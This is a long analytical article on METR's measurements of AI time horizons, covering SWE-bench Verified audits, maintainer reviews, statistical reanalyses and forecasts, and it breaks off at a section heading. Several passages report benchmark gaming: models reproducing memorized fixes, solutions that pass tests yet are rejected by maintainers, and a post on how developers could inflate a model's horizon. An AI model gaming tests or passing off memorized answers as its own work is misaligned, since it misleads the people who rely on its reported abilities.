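On SWE-bench Verified, the horizon doubled about every 70 days. Kwa and colleagues compared this with 104 days for the 2024 models on their own tasks. Their revised paper keeps the 70-day figure but compares it with 143 days.

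Between the first and last models compared, the time horizon doubled about two and a half times as fast on SWE-bench Verified as on METR's tasks. The first model, the November 2023 version of GPT-4, came out 395 days before the last, o1. On SWE-bench Verified the horizon grew from 1.18 to 51.21 minutes, which is 5.4 doublings, or one every 73 days. On METR's tasks it grew from 8.56 to 39.21 minutes, which is 2.2 doublings, or one every 180 days.

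Fitting a line to all six models gives a similar contrast, with a doubling time of 70 days on SWE-bench Verified, as METR reported, and 155 days on METR's tasks. Leaving out the one model from 2023 changes these to 54 and 107 days. With the same models on both sets of tasks, growth was about twice as fast on SWE-bench Verified as on METR's tasks, a wider gap than the one between 70 and 104 days.

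The ratio in the table falls from more than 7 for the two oldest models to less than 1 for o1. If SWE-bench Verified were simply harder than METR's suite, the ratio would be about the same for every model, and the two slopes would agree. The disagreement comes mostly from the two oldest models, whose horizons are the least certain. Both horizons are shorter than 3.9 minutes, the shortest length that METR gave any task in the benchmark, so METR had to extend the fitted curves beyond the data to estimate them.

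The 70-day estimate is imprecise because it comes from only six models released within 13 months. Based on their scatter around the fitted line, its 95% interval is about 45 to 151 days.

Differences between scaffolds add to the uncertainty, because METR did not control how other people ran the models. Brand and Denain give the example of GPT-4o, which scores 23% with one scaffold and 33% with another. If the newer models in METR's comparison had better scaffolds, part of the growth came from the software around the models.

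### Did the annotators underrate the easy tasks?

Kwa and colleagues suspected that 70 days was too fast because the annotators' estimates were too low for the easiest tasks. To check, they had baseliners attempt six of the tasks. Four that the annotators had put at under 15 minutes took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. Their geometric mean is

(8 × 26 × 67 × 84)^(1/4) ≈ 32.9 minutes.

This is more than eight times the 3.9 minutes METR had used, and longer than the 30 minutes it had used for the next range up. Two tasks in the one-to-four-hour range each took between two and three hours, close to the two hours METR had assumed.

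Underestimating the times for only the easy tasks makes the slope too steep. Suppose a weak model solves half of the easy tasks and nothing harder. If those tasks really take 33 minutes but are rated at 4, the model's horizon is estimated at about 4 minutes instead of 33. A strong model that solves nearly all the easy tasks and half of the two-hour ones has a horizon of about two hours either way. The error lowers the weak model's horizon but not the strong one's, so progress between them looks faster than it was.

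An error of this size could explain most of the disagreement with METR's suite. Multiplying the horizon of the November 2023 GPT-4 by 8.4, the ratio of 32.9 to 3.9, raises it from 1.18 minutes to about 10. If o1's horizon stays at 51 minutes, the doubling time between the two models rises from 73 days to about 167, close to the 180 days measured on METR's tasks. The same correction gives Claude 3 Opus a horizon of 7 minutes, compared with 6.4 on METR's tasks.

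But four timings are very weak evidence for a correction that large. They range from 8 to 84 minutes, and a standard 95% interval for their geometric mean runs from about 6 minutes to 3 hours. If the true figure is 6 minutes, the doubling time between GPT-4 and o1 rises only from 73 days to about 82. Brand and Denain also thought that six tasks, about 1% of the benchmark, were too few for strong conclusions.

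Nobody timed the tasks rated at 15 minutes to an hour either, and they make up more than half of the benchmark. If the annotators also underestimated how long those tasks take, o1's estimated horizon is too short, and correcting it would restore some of the fast growth.

The largest errors are probably on the easiest tasks. The annotators assumed an engineer who already knew the code, but METR's baseliners did not know it. Learning the code, like reading instructions, probably takes a fairly fixed amount of time, so it lengthens short tasks proportionally more.

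On this account, the annotators' estimate of five minutes may be fair for someone who knows the code. Measured by how long tasks take that person, the horizon may have doubled much faster than METR's suite suggests. METR's seven-month figure is based on how long tasks take a skilled newcomer. The two measures can give different doubling times because the ratio between them changes with the length of the task.

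METR's choice of one minute as the lower limit also affects the doubling time. A limit of five minutes would have been just as reasonable and would have given the easy tasks a length of 8.7 minutes. If GPT-4's horizon had risen in proportion, the doubling time between it and o1 would have been about 92 days instead of 73.

None of these corrections raises the doubling time on SWE-bench Verified above seven months, so the check is good evidence that the fast progress of 2024 was not limited to METR's tasks. It gives little support for any specific doubling time. It also includes no model from before November 2023, so it cannot test the first four and a half years of the trend.

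### What later audits found

SWE-bench Verified has since lost most of its value for measuring the best models. On 23 February 2026, OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting scores on it and recommended that other developers do the same. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons: faulty tests, and models that had seen the answers.

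OpenAI had experienced engineers check for faulty tests in 138 problems that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. The engineers found serious faults in 59.4% of these, or about 82 problems, so at least 16% of the whole benchmark is faulty. In June 2025, Brand and Denain had estimated an error rate of 5% to 10%.

The most common fault was tests that required details the problem description didn't give. In one problem, the tests import a new function called get_annotation, a name the description never mentions, so a correct solution that gives the function a different name fails. Other tests checked for extra features that the description had left out.

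The problems and their solutions are also public, and developers train models on public code. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview could each reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem for some tasks. Gemini did so for one problem from its ID number alone. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, its reasoning included the name of a parameter that the tests required but the description did not specify, and the version of Django that had introduced it.

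Faulty tests and memorized answers distort METR's 2025 check less than they distort recent scores. Faulty tests mainly lower the scores of strong models, because weak models would have failed many of those problems anyway, so the measured growth would be too slow. Memorized answers would make it too fast if the newer models had memorized more of them. OpenAI did not test any of METR's six models for memorization, but all six could have had many of the answers in their training data, since half of the issues date from 2020 or earlier.

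METR would learn little from repeating the check with 2026 models. Epoch AI now labels SWE-bench Verified "Flawed", and reports that models' scores rose significantly when it upgraded its scaffold in February 2026. There is no obvious replacement either. OpenAI had recommended SWE-bench Pro, on which the best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI withdrew that recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, after an audit suggested that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks were also broken.

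### Solutions that pass the tests but not the maintainers

Even a sound test doesn't cover everything a software project's maintainers care about, such as whether new code is readable, follows the project's conventions and leaves everything else working. In an early study, METR (2025) reviewed one model's solutions to 18 tasks and warned that automatic scoring may overestimate what agents can do in practice.

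For a larger study, METR (2026) recruited four maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified. They reviewed 296 AI-written solutions to 95 of the 500 tasks and decided whether they would accept each one. METR did not tell them which solutions came from AI. To allow for the maintainers' strictness, it also gave them 47 of the original human fixes, which the projects had all accepted at the time. The maintainers accepted 68% of those.

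After adjusting for this, METR found that maintainers would reject about half of the AI solutions that had passed the tests. Some were only untidy, while others failed to solve the problem or broke other code. The agents had only one attempt, whereas a human programmer would normally get comments and revise. METR therefore did not treat the result as a limit on what the models could do, and thought better prompting might fix many of the problems.

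METR also calculated each model's horizon twice, first counting a solution as a success if it passed the tests and then only if a maintainer would accept it.

| Model | Horizon by automatic tests | Horizon by maintainers' decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (old) | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
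| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon is six or seven times longer when its work is scored by the tests than when it is judged by the maintainers. METR considered this difference in level its most robust finding about horizons. The exact size of the difference is less certain, because METR again took the task lengths from the annotators' ranges. The horizons based on maintainers' judgments are close to the assumed length of the easiest tasks. If those tasks actually take half an hour, these horizons are too short and the difference is smaller than estimated.

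The growth rates are much harder to compare. Between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude Sonnet 4.5, released about 15 months apart, the horizon doubled roughly every four months by the tests and every eight months by the maintainers' decisions. But GPT-5 did no better with the maintainers than a model from more than a year earlier, which shows how erratic these horizons are. The 95% interval for the difference between the two doubling times, which METR called too wide to take seriously, runs from 158 months shorter for the tests to 2 months longer.

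The maintainers' acceptance rates rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than the test scores (standard error 5.5). When METR kept only the models that were the best available at their release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points (standard error 12.1). These results leave open whether usable work improved more slowly than test scores.

The four-month doubling time on the automatic tests is much longer than the 70 days METR found with older models on the same benchmark, and close to METR's estimate of 4.3 months for its own tasks since 2023. It comes from only two models and a fifth of the benchmark, but it suggests that the 70-day rate did not last.

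METR's suite also uses automatic scoring, so its horizons probably overstate how much usable work a model can do too. This overstatement would not change the doubling time if the share of unusable solutions stayed the same over the years, but the maintainers' study cannot show whether it did.

### Issues from METR's own code

METR also tested GPT-4o, the newer Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 on a few tasks that its staff needed done. Kwa and colleagues took five recent issues from one of METR's own code repositories and split one in two. The issues were not public, so the models could not have seen the answers. Maintainers graded the solutions by hand, giving 1 for work they could accept as it was, 0.75 for work with only trivial flaws, 0.25 for work that needed changes first and 0 for work that needed a fundamental rewrite.

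Contractors took about 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers on four issues. Three issues that took a maintainer 5 minutes each took contractors 69, 81 and 93 minutes, though the 69 minutes was for a slightly different version of the issue. The fourth took a maintainer 20 minutes and a contractor 113, and the contractor's solution scored only 0.25. The smallest ratio comes from this longest issue, which fits the idea that learning an unfamiliar codebase takes a roughly fixed amount of time.

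These issues can help show whose time better predicts what a model can do. With β set to 1, as it was earlier for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR's curve predicts a success rate of h/(h + t). The table compares this prediction, averaged over the four issues, with each model's average grade.

| Model | Average grade | Prediction from maintainers' times | Prediction from contractors' times |
|---|---|---|---|
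| GPT-4o | 0.09 | 0.56 | 0.10 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new) | 0.36 | 0.79 | 0.25 |
| o1 | 0.43 | 0.83 | 0.31 |

The contractors' times come much closer for all three models. Kwa and colleagues reached the same conclusion, and suggested that time horizons correspond better to the work of someone new to the code than to an experienced maintainer's. The comparison with a success rate is only approximate, though, because it covers just four issues and the grades include partial credit.

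The averages also hide large differences between issues. The simplest issue for the maintainers, writing comments in ten Python files, took them less than five minutes, but none of the models managed it in about 30 attempts. The models could often do another five-minute job, which was to add a missing step that created a folder. Kwa and colleagues noticed that the contractors often struggled because they did not know the tools and had to ask what a particular program was, whereas the models knew the tools but had trouble with the wider context of a real codebase.

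These findings concern the level of the time horizon. A maintainer can do in about 3 to 12 minutes what takes a contractor an hour on this code, and somebody still has to check the model's work. Maintainers took an average of 3.5 minutes to grade each attempt, which offsets most of the time saved on a five-minute fix.

The experiment gives no usable estimate of the slope because the three models were released within seven months of one another and each scored zero on half of the tasks.

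### Time horizons in other fields

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) looked beyond software engineering, using existing benchmarks in science, mathematics, programming, computer use, video and robotics, along with data on Tesla's self-driving software. METR combined published scores with whatever information it could find about how long the tasks take people, and ran almost no new experiments.

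Where results were available for individual tasks or for easy, medium and hard groups, METR fitted a logistic curve much like its original one, with an allowance for guessing on multiple-choice questions. Many benchmarks publish only an overall score, which isn't enough to determine both the horizon and the slope of the curve. For those, METR assumed the average slope from its own suite and found the horizon that would produce the published score. When it tested this method on its own suite, the horizons were usually within 25% of the original estimates and always within a factor of two.

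Self-driving needed a different method. METR treated an hour of driving without the human having to take over as success on a one-hour task. If takeovers happen at a constant rate, with an average of M minutes between them, the chance of driving for t minutes without one is e^(−t/M). This equals one half when

t = M ln 2 ≈ 0.69M.

A car that needs help once an hour on average therefore has a 50% horizon of about 42 minutes.

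Models had time horizons of 50 to 200 minutes or more on graduate-level science questions, competition mathematics and programming problems. Their horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter on tasks that involve operating a computer through its screen or a web browser. Difficulty with the mouse may explain some of this gap. OSWorld, the paper that introduced one of the computer-use benchmarks, reports inaccurate mouse clicks in more than 75% of the failures examined.

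The growth rates differed much less, which makes this the clearest example of two kinds of work that differ in level but not in growth rate. Horizons in science, mathematics and programming were doubling every two to six months, and those for computer use were growing at similar rates. A fiftyfold gap is 5.6 doublings, or a little under two years at four months each, so METR described computer use as about two years behind.

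Tesla's self-driving software was the main exception, with a doubling time of about 20 months. METR cautioned that this rate may not represent self-driving in general, because Waymo was probably far ahead of Tesla but does not publish the necessary data. Growth was not clearly slower than exponential in any of the fields.

Some benchmarks had no meaningful horizon to measure. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 82% of questions correctly about videos under two minutes long and 67% about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. If that decline continued, its success rate would reach 50% only for videos more than 1,000 minutes long. A longer video does not necessarily make a question about it harder, since the answer may depend on a few moments. Similarly, the price of a freelance programming job did not predict whether o1 could do it. METR therefore had to check for each benchmark whether longer tasks were harder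 for models.

Many of the human times behind these results were rough. For one set of mathematics problems, a METR researcher timed himself on 28 questions. For the programming problems, he used 8, 20 and 40 minutes for easy, medium and hard, based on what he remembered from practising for job interviews. METR warned that the estimated trends were fairly sensitive to such choices, so no single doubling time in the study deserves much weight.

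The fields chosen may also be ones where AI improves unusually fast. People tend to build benchmarks for skills that AI seems likely to acquire soon, and tasks that a program can score easily are also easier to train models on. METR pointed out that management and nursing, two of the most common well-paid occupations in the United States, rely on skills that are mostly missing from its data.

Even so, results from separately built benchmarks broadly agree, and METR found similar progress on its messier and cleaner tasks. Both findings make it unlikely that the rapid growth METR measured came from its particular tasks alone. Doubling times ranged from about three months for competition mathematics to 20 months for Tesla, a far wider range than the bootstrap interval for METR's own suite.

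METR compared these other fields with its doubling time of about four months since 2024, rather than the seven months for 2019 to 2025. It suggested using older image-recognition tests, such as ImageNet, to establish a longer trend. Until someone does that, the estimate for the years between GPT-2 and GPT-4 depends almost entirely on METR's own short tasks.

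## Reanalyses of the same data

METR publishes its analysis code and the results of its agent runs, so outsiders can repeat the calculation with different assumptions. These reanalyses can reveal a poor formula or a neglected source of uncertainty, but any faults in the tasks also affect the new results. A reanalysis changes the doubling time only if it shifts the horizons of old and new models by different factors.

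### Ord's half-life

METR's logistic curve describes how success falls as tasks get longer, but gives no reason for the fall. Two months after METR's announcement, Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple one. Suppose an agent runs the same risk of a fatal mistake in every minute of a task, counted in human working time. If λ is that rate of failure, the chance of completing a task of t minutes is

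p = e^(−λt).

Radioactive atoms decay in the same way, and the agent's 50% horizon is its half-life. Solving for t gives the horizon at any success rate p:

T_p = −ln p/λ.

Dividing the 80% horizon by the 50% horizon cancels the unknown λ:

T₈₀/T₅₀ = ln 0.8/ln 0.5 ≈ 0.32.

An agent with an 80% chance of completing one stretch of work has a 0.8³, or 51%, chance of completing three such stretches in a row, so its 50% horizon is about three times its 80% horizon.

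For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR measured an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25. Ord's formula gives an 80% horizon of 19 minutes, which he considered close enough given the noise in the data. The formula fits the average model less well, since the average model's 80% horizon is only about a fifth of its 50% horizon.

Part of the gap may come from METR's method, because noise in the human times and a mistake that METR later corrected made the 80% horizons too short. Ord also pointed out that some tasks may carry more risk per minute than others. Averaging over such a mixture gives a curve that falls quickly at first and then more slowly, which also lowers the ratio.

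The two curves differ most on long tasks. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Ord's formula predicts a 6% success rate on four-hour tasks and 0.4% on eight-hour tasks, while METR's curve predicts 20% and 11%. The model succeeded less than 10% of the time on tasks of more than about four hours, and 4% of the time on the eight-hour RE-Bench problems, so its true success rates seem to lie between the two predictions.

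Ord judged that his curve fitted about as well as METR's overall, with one adjustable number per model instead of two, and asked for a formal comparison. METR partly provided one in March 2026 by testing a Weibull curve, a more flexible version of Ord's that lets the risk of failure rise or fall during a task. It predicted results on unseen tasks about as well as METR's logistic curve. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) used a different set of problems and found that exponential decay and METR's curve ranked models similarly and gave horizons of the same order of magnitude.

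If Ord is right, a long task is a series of steps in which failing any one means failing the task, and agents are bad at recovering from mistakes. Doubling the length of a task would then square the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing a one-day task would have a 25% chance of completing a two-day task.

People seem to do better than this on long tasks. METR's baseliners succeeded on about 50% of 1.5-hour tasks. Ord's model would then predict a success rate of 0.4% at 12 hours, but the curve fitted to their results was still above 20%. (Ord gives the 12-hour prediction as 6.25%, which is the correct figure for 6 hours.) People may be better at repairing earlier mistakes, or the curve may fall slowly only because it mixes stronger and weaker baseliners.

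Ord's model also accounts for the nearly identical doubling times of the 50% and 80% horizons. If the hazard rate λ halves every seven months, the horizon at any success rate p, which is −ln(p)/λ, doubles every seven months. But any curve that keeps its shape from one AI system to the next has this property. Ord also took the seven-month figure from METR, so his analysis does not change the estimated doubling time. It mainly changes the estimated horizons at high success rates, which METR could not measure. The 99% horizon would be about one-seventieth of the 50% horizon and, at METR's growth rate, would reach any given length about four years after the 50% horizon did.

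### METR's correction and the 80% horizon

Until 3 March 2026, METR chose the horizon h and slope β for each model by maximizing

C × (log-likelihood) − β², with C = 10.

The log-likelihood measures how probable the curve makes the observed passes and failures. The second term penalizes steep slopes. METR has since raised C to 100,000, so the penalty no longer has any practical effect.

This mistake did affect the slope of the trend, making growth look too fast. The penalty flattened each model's curve. A strong model passes most of the tasks, so its results mainly determine the upper part of its curve, and flattening the curve moves its 50% point towards longer tasks. A weak model fails most of them, so flattening moves its 50% point towards shorter tasks.

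The correction has little effect on the six-year figure. Lowering Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon by 20%, the correction's largest effect on any recent model, would remove only a third of a doubling out of 10.8. The doubling time calculated from the first and last models would rise from 204 days to 210. Over a period with only four doublings, the same reduction would lower the measured pace by 8%.

METR also showed that, when a logistic curve is fitted, better results can lower a model's 50% horizon. It altered Claude Opus 4.6's results so that the model passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, when it had actually failed some. The model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, because the fitted curve became steeper without the failures on easy tasks. Its 80% horizon nearly doubled. No other model's 50% horizon changed substantially in this test, so the problem has little effect on the trend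 to early 2025.

In *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, Jonas Moss refitted METR's results with an item response model that lets tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. He argued that METR's 80% horizons were about ten times too long. He estimated a doubling time of 4.3 months for recent models, with a 95% interval of 3.7 to 5.1, in line with METR's own estimate for the enlarged suite.

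Moss's argument depends on whether an 80% success rate refers to a task of average difficulty for its length or to a task picked at random from those of that length. Very hard tasks lower the random-task success rate more than very easy ones can raise it, since no model can succeed more than 100% of the time. He put Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon at 21 minutes for a task of average difficulty and 0.8 minutes for a random one. METR's figure was 15 minutes.

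A METR researcher replied that METR fits its curve to every task of each length, including the hard ones, so its horizons are closer to the random-task definition. Moss withdrew his description of METR's method but stood by his estimates.

A statistician who works with METR had built a similar model and got 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's. He suspected that Moss had treated researchers' guesses of task length like measured times, which would exaggerate how much tasks of the same length differ. They disagree only about how long the horizons are, and Moss said that this moved forecast dates by no more than about a year.

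### Equal multiples and unequal steps

METR's curve assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian dropped this assumption. Using 228 tasks from METR's enlarged suite and 26 models, they fitted

ln(p/(1 − p)) = α − βf(log₂ t),

where α is a model's ability and f converts human time into difficulty for AI. They made f a spline, which is a smooth curve built from short pieces, and required only that it never fall. All the models share the same f and β. A model's 50% horizon is the task length at which f equals α/β.

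A fuller version of their model gives each task its own difficulty and lets related tasks be alike. It also accounts for repeated runs often giving the same result. If runs were independent, METR's type of curve would predict that about 60% of the sets of runs by one model on one task would be all passes or all failures. The actual share was 83%, so extra runs add less information than METR's calculation assumes.

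To test these models, Nguyen and Fithian divided the 79 task families into five groups and predicted each group's results from the other four. Both versions beat a METR-style curve on all 12 accuracy measures. Much of the improvement came from AI models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. For most individual AI models, the difference could be due to chance.

The fitted f is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to a straight line elsewhere. As a simplified example, suppose difficulty rises by one point for each doubling of task length, except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it rises by only one point in total. If successive models gained one point of ability every seven months, their horizon would grow from 1 minute to 2 minutes in the first seven months, to 30 minutes in the next seven, and to an hour in the seven after that. The horizon would double once, then almost four times,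 then once again, even though ability grew steadily.

In METR's original series, GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 have horizons below this range, so horizon and ability should rise together in the early part of the trend. The six frontier models from GPT-4 to the newer Claude 3.5 Sonnet are inside the range, where a small gain in ability, or a small error in measuring it, changes the horizon a lot. Some of Nguyen and Fithian's horizons for such models are outside METR's 95% intervals. By o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, each further doubling again requires a substantial gain in ability.

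The six-year slope hardly depends on the six models in the flat range. Leaving them all out changes the doubling time in a straight-line fit to the original horizons from 209 days to 204. The estimates that start in 2023 or 2024 depend more on these models, because their earliest horizons are all in this range.

Another of Nguyen and Fithian's results supports METR's chart. The rescaled abilities from their fuller model matched METR's horizons on a logarithmic scale almost exactly, with an R² of 0.996. By assuming a straight line, METR seems to have produced a good measure of general ability, even where its figures are poor estimates of task length. A steady rise on the chart can then represent steady improvement, and the flat range alone is unlikely to explain the apparent speed-up in 2024. It is still unclear how many minutes of human work the GPT-4-era models could handle.

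The flat range begins near the point where METR's suite switches from single-step SWAA questions to HCAST tasks on a computer, so it may be specific to this suite. Nguyen and Fithian warn that other flat or steep ranges could appear if METR adds tasks longer than the current maximum of about 30 hours.

### Uncertain human times

In November 2026, ErnestScribbler reanalyzed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, or at most about three weeks from the original 212 days.

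The horizons were much less certain than the doubling time. Skilled people differ widely in speed, and METR's baseliners as a group may have been faster or slower than a typical professional. An error as large as the usual spread between people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3, so Claude 3.7 Sonnet's could be anywhere from 26 minutes to 2 hours 16 minutes. If the error applied equally to every task, it would shift the horizons without changing the doubling time.

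Counting the baseliners' failed attempts raised horizons by 28% to 47%. Even if the oldest model's horizon rose by 28% and the newest model's by 47%, the growth between them would increase by only a fifth of a doubling.

#### Stronger people on harder tasks

ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had stronger baseliners on its harder tasks, a bias that might change the doubling time. If an expert spent one hour on a hard task that would take an average contractor two, METR would rate the task too short, while an easy task done by an average contractor would get the right rating. Like leaving out failed attempts, this would make progress look slower than it was.

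This could happen even if METR assigned people at random, because only successful attempts count towards a task's length, and stronger people are more likely to succeed at a hard task.

If the people who set the ratings for hour-long tasks were 2.3 times as fast as those who set them for the shortest tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon would be 1.2 doublings longer. The doubling time calculated from GPT-2 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet would fall from 204 days to 184.

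Testing for this would require records of who attempted each task. METR's public data include only one combined time per task, and ErnestScribbler has asked for the rest. METR says that contractors on software tasks had more experience than those on machine learning or security tasks, so skill varied with the kind of task, but this does not show whether skill rose with task length. If less skilled people worked on the longer tasks, the bias would be in the opposite direction.

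#### Noise in the longest tasks

Random errors can also affect the slope, because the longest ratings tend to be overestimates. METR estimated the effect by adding noise to its task lengths, recording how the horizons changed, and extrapolating back to zero noise. This suggested that correcting for the noise could lower Opus 4.6's horizon by 25% to 40%, though METR stressed how uncertain the method was. Such noise could exaggerate growth in 2026, but it has little effect on the estimate for 2019 to early 2025.

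### The threshold and the choice of tasks

The doubling time of 1.9 months in *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* comes from comparing models with METR's baseliners instead of using a fixed 50% threshold. The horizon in that analysis is the task length t at which the model's logistic curve crosses the human one. Setting the two success rates equal gives

log t = (β_m log h_m − β_h log h_h)/(β_m − β_h),

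where the subscripts m and h stand for the model and the humans. As the two slopes approach each other, the denominator approaches zero and the crossing point can race off towards infinity.

This makes the measure extremely sensitive to the human data. The title of *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* illustrates this with a figure equal to more than 800,000 years.

*How to game the METR plot* points out that the topics of METR's tasks are public and that only 14 tasks took people between one and four hours. A developer that trained its model on similar problems could therefore raise the model's horizon considerably, perhaps without meaning to. One reply was that the case for exponential progress also rests on the preceding six years and on similar trends in other data. This is a good defence of the long-run slope, because the slope hardly depends on any one recent model,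 but it is a weaker defence of a recent model's own horizon.

Nathan Witkin, who published the essay *Against the METR Graph* in January 2026, does not accept other benchmarks as support for METR's estimate. In a comment on the news site Transformer, he argued that they have many of the same faults as METR's. He wrote that annotators often guessed how long the tasks take humans, the tasks are unrealistic in similar ways, and AI developers train their models heavily for all of the benchmarks. Agreement between the benchmarks could therefore come from shared errors.

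If the guesses are wrong by a constant factor, or the lack of realism holds back every model equally, these faults change only the level of the trend. Training could change its slope. If developers have put more and more effort into training models on tasks like these, horizons will have grown faster than the models' ability to do other work.

METR concedes part of this in its January 2026 note, accepting that its own suite, like the benchmarks in its study of other fields, may favour skills that AI is about to acquire and skills that developers can easily train for. Either effect would leave the seven-month figure correct for METR's tasks but too short for software work in general. Refitting the same data cannot measure either effect.

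## Later measurements as a test of the estimate

Models released after March 2025 provide a different kind of check on the estimate, because METR published its trend line before anyone had measured them. If the time horizon kept doubling every 212 days, these models should fall close to an extension of that line.

### The one-month forecast

In the original paper, Kwa and colleagues extended the trend line to forecast that AI would reach a 50% time horizon of one month between late 2028 and early 2031. They counted a month as 167 hours, roughly what a full-time employee works.

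Kwa and colleagues had two reasons for choosing a month as the task length in their forecast. Ngo had written that an AI able to outperform most experts who are given a month would be better than people are at founding companies, building large applications and making scientific discoveries. A month is also about how long new employees take to learn enough about a company to become useful. But the forecast covered only software tasks, which is a lower standard than Ngo's.

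A one-month horizon is eight doublings beyond o1's 39 minutes, so the forecast date for reaching it depends far more on the doubling time than on o1's exact horizon. If the doubling time were twice as long, the date would be 4.8 years later. Testing the forecast therefore mostly means testing the doubling time.

The revised paper gives slightly different dates, with a central estimate of mid-2029 and a range starting in mid-2028. The range ends in mid-2031 in the introduction but in mid-2030 in the conclusion. A second forecast, based only on the faster trend of 2024 and 2025, gives a 50% chance that the date falls in late 2026 or 2027. Kwa and colleagues had little confidence in it because it relied on only seven models.

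### The January 2026 re-estimate

By January 2026, METR had measured enough new models to fit the line again. With models up to Claude Opus 4.5 included, the doubling time since 2019 was 196 days on both the original suite (TH1, 170 tasks) and the enlarged one (TH1.1, 228 tasks). METR rounded this to seven months, although it is closer to six and a half.

The match between the two suites is weaker evidence for the estimate than it appears. METR re-estimated only 14 models on the new suite, leaving out those that were no longer available or had been far from the frontier. It reused the old horizons for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, because running them on the new suite would have required major changes to the scaffold. These three models have the most influence on the six-year slope, so the two fits were bound to be similar.

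The trend since 2023 contains no reused values, and its doubling time fell from 165 days on the old suite to 131 days on the new one. METR described this as 20% faster progress, but a doubling time about 20% shorter means the pace is about 26% faster. For models since 2024, the doubling time fell from 109 days to 89.

Horizon estimates fell for older models and rose for newer ones on the new suite. The estimate for the original GPT-4 fell by 35% and that for the November 2023 version by 57%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's rose by 7%, o3's by 29%, GPT-5's by 55% and Claude Opus 4.5's by 11%.

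These changes affect the two trends differently because the models sit at different places on each line. The average release date on the long-run line is around November 2023, when the second of those GPT-4 versions came out. Lowering a point in the middle of a line lowers the whole line but doesn't change its slope. Estimates for most of the 2024 models also fell while those for the 2025 models rose, and these changes nearly cancel out in the six-year fit.

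The new suite gives lower time horizons for the two GPT-4 versions. These are the earliest points on the line that starts in 2023, so lowering them makes the line steeper. In a straight-line fit to the record-setting models, the lower GPT-4 estimates account for about three-fifths of the drop in doubling time from 165 days to 131. The longer horizons of the 2025 models account for only about a quarter.

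METR also noticed that a straight line fit the new long-run data slightly less well than the old data (R² was slightly lower). This would happen if the recent slope had become steeper while the average slope stayed the same.

### Extending the line to later models

A more direct test starts from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 59 minutes and doubles it every 212 days. Claude Opus 4.5 came out 273 days after Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so its predicted horizon is 59 × 2^(273/212) ≈ 144 minutes, or 2.4 hours. The table compares predicted and measured horizons in hours for five models, with 95% intervals in brackets.

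| Model | Release date | Predicted | Measured on TH1 | Measured on TH1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 16 April 2025 | 1.2 | 1.6 (0.8 to 2.8) | 2.0 (1.2 to 3.4) |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 1.7 | 2.3 (1.1 to 4.7) | 3.6 (2.0 to 8.0) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | 2.4 | 4.8 (1.8 to 21) | 5.3 (2.8 to 12) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | 3.0 | not measured | 12 (5.3 to 66) |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7 April 2026 | 3.7 | not measured | probably at least 16 |

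The forecast held up fairly well for the first six months. After GPT-5 came out, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at about 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 in 2024 and 210 historically. Greenblatt had thought there were reasonable arguments for expecting an eight-hour horizon by then, but he saw progress somewhat faster than the old trend, with no very large jumps.

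Claude Opus 4.5's horizon was about twice the predicted 2.4 hours, but its interval on the original suite was wide enough to include the prediction. On the enlarged suite, the prediction falls just below the interval. That miss is too small to mean much, because METR calculated these horizons before its March 2026 correction, which lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. A reduction of that size would bring the prediction back inside the interval.

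The forecast fails much more clearly for Claude Opus 4.6. The model's corrected horizon of 12 hours is four times the predicted 3 hours, and even the bottom of its interval is well above the prediction. A doubling time of 171 days, the shortest in METR's original interval, raises the prediction only to 4 hours. Starting from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's measured horizon also favors the forecast, because that model was above the fitted line. Starting from the line itself gives 2.1 hours.

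Measurement error could explain part of the gap. When METR removed the public tasks, Claude Opus 4.6's horizon fell to about 7 hours, which is still more than twice the prediction. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon is also uncertain. If it were 106 minutes, the top of its interval on the new suite, the prediction for Claude Opus 4.6 would rise to 5.5 hours, just consistent with its measured horizon. But this explanation would require METR's tasks to have made Claude 3.7 Sonnet look much too weak and Claude Opus 4.6 much too strong, and errors that models share usually shift their estimates in the same direction.

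Picking the model with the longest horizon also makes the forecast look worse. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which METR added to its results in April 2026, had horizons of a little under 6 hours, half that of Claude Opus 4.6. Both still exceeded the roughly 3.5 hours that the old rate predicts for the best model of March 2026. Growth therefore beat the forecast even if Claude Opus 4.6 is left out, though by a smaller margin.

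### Where the task suite runs out

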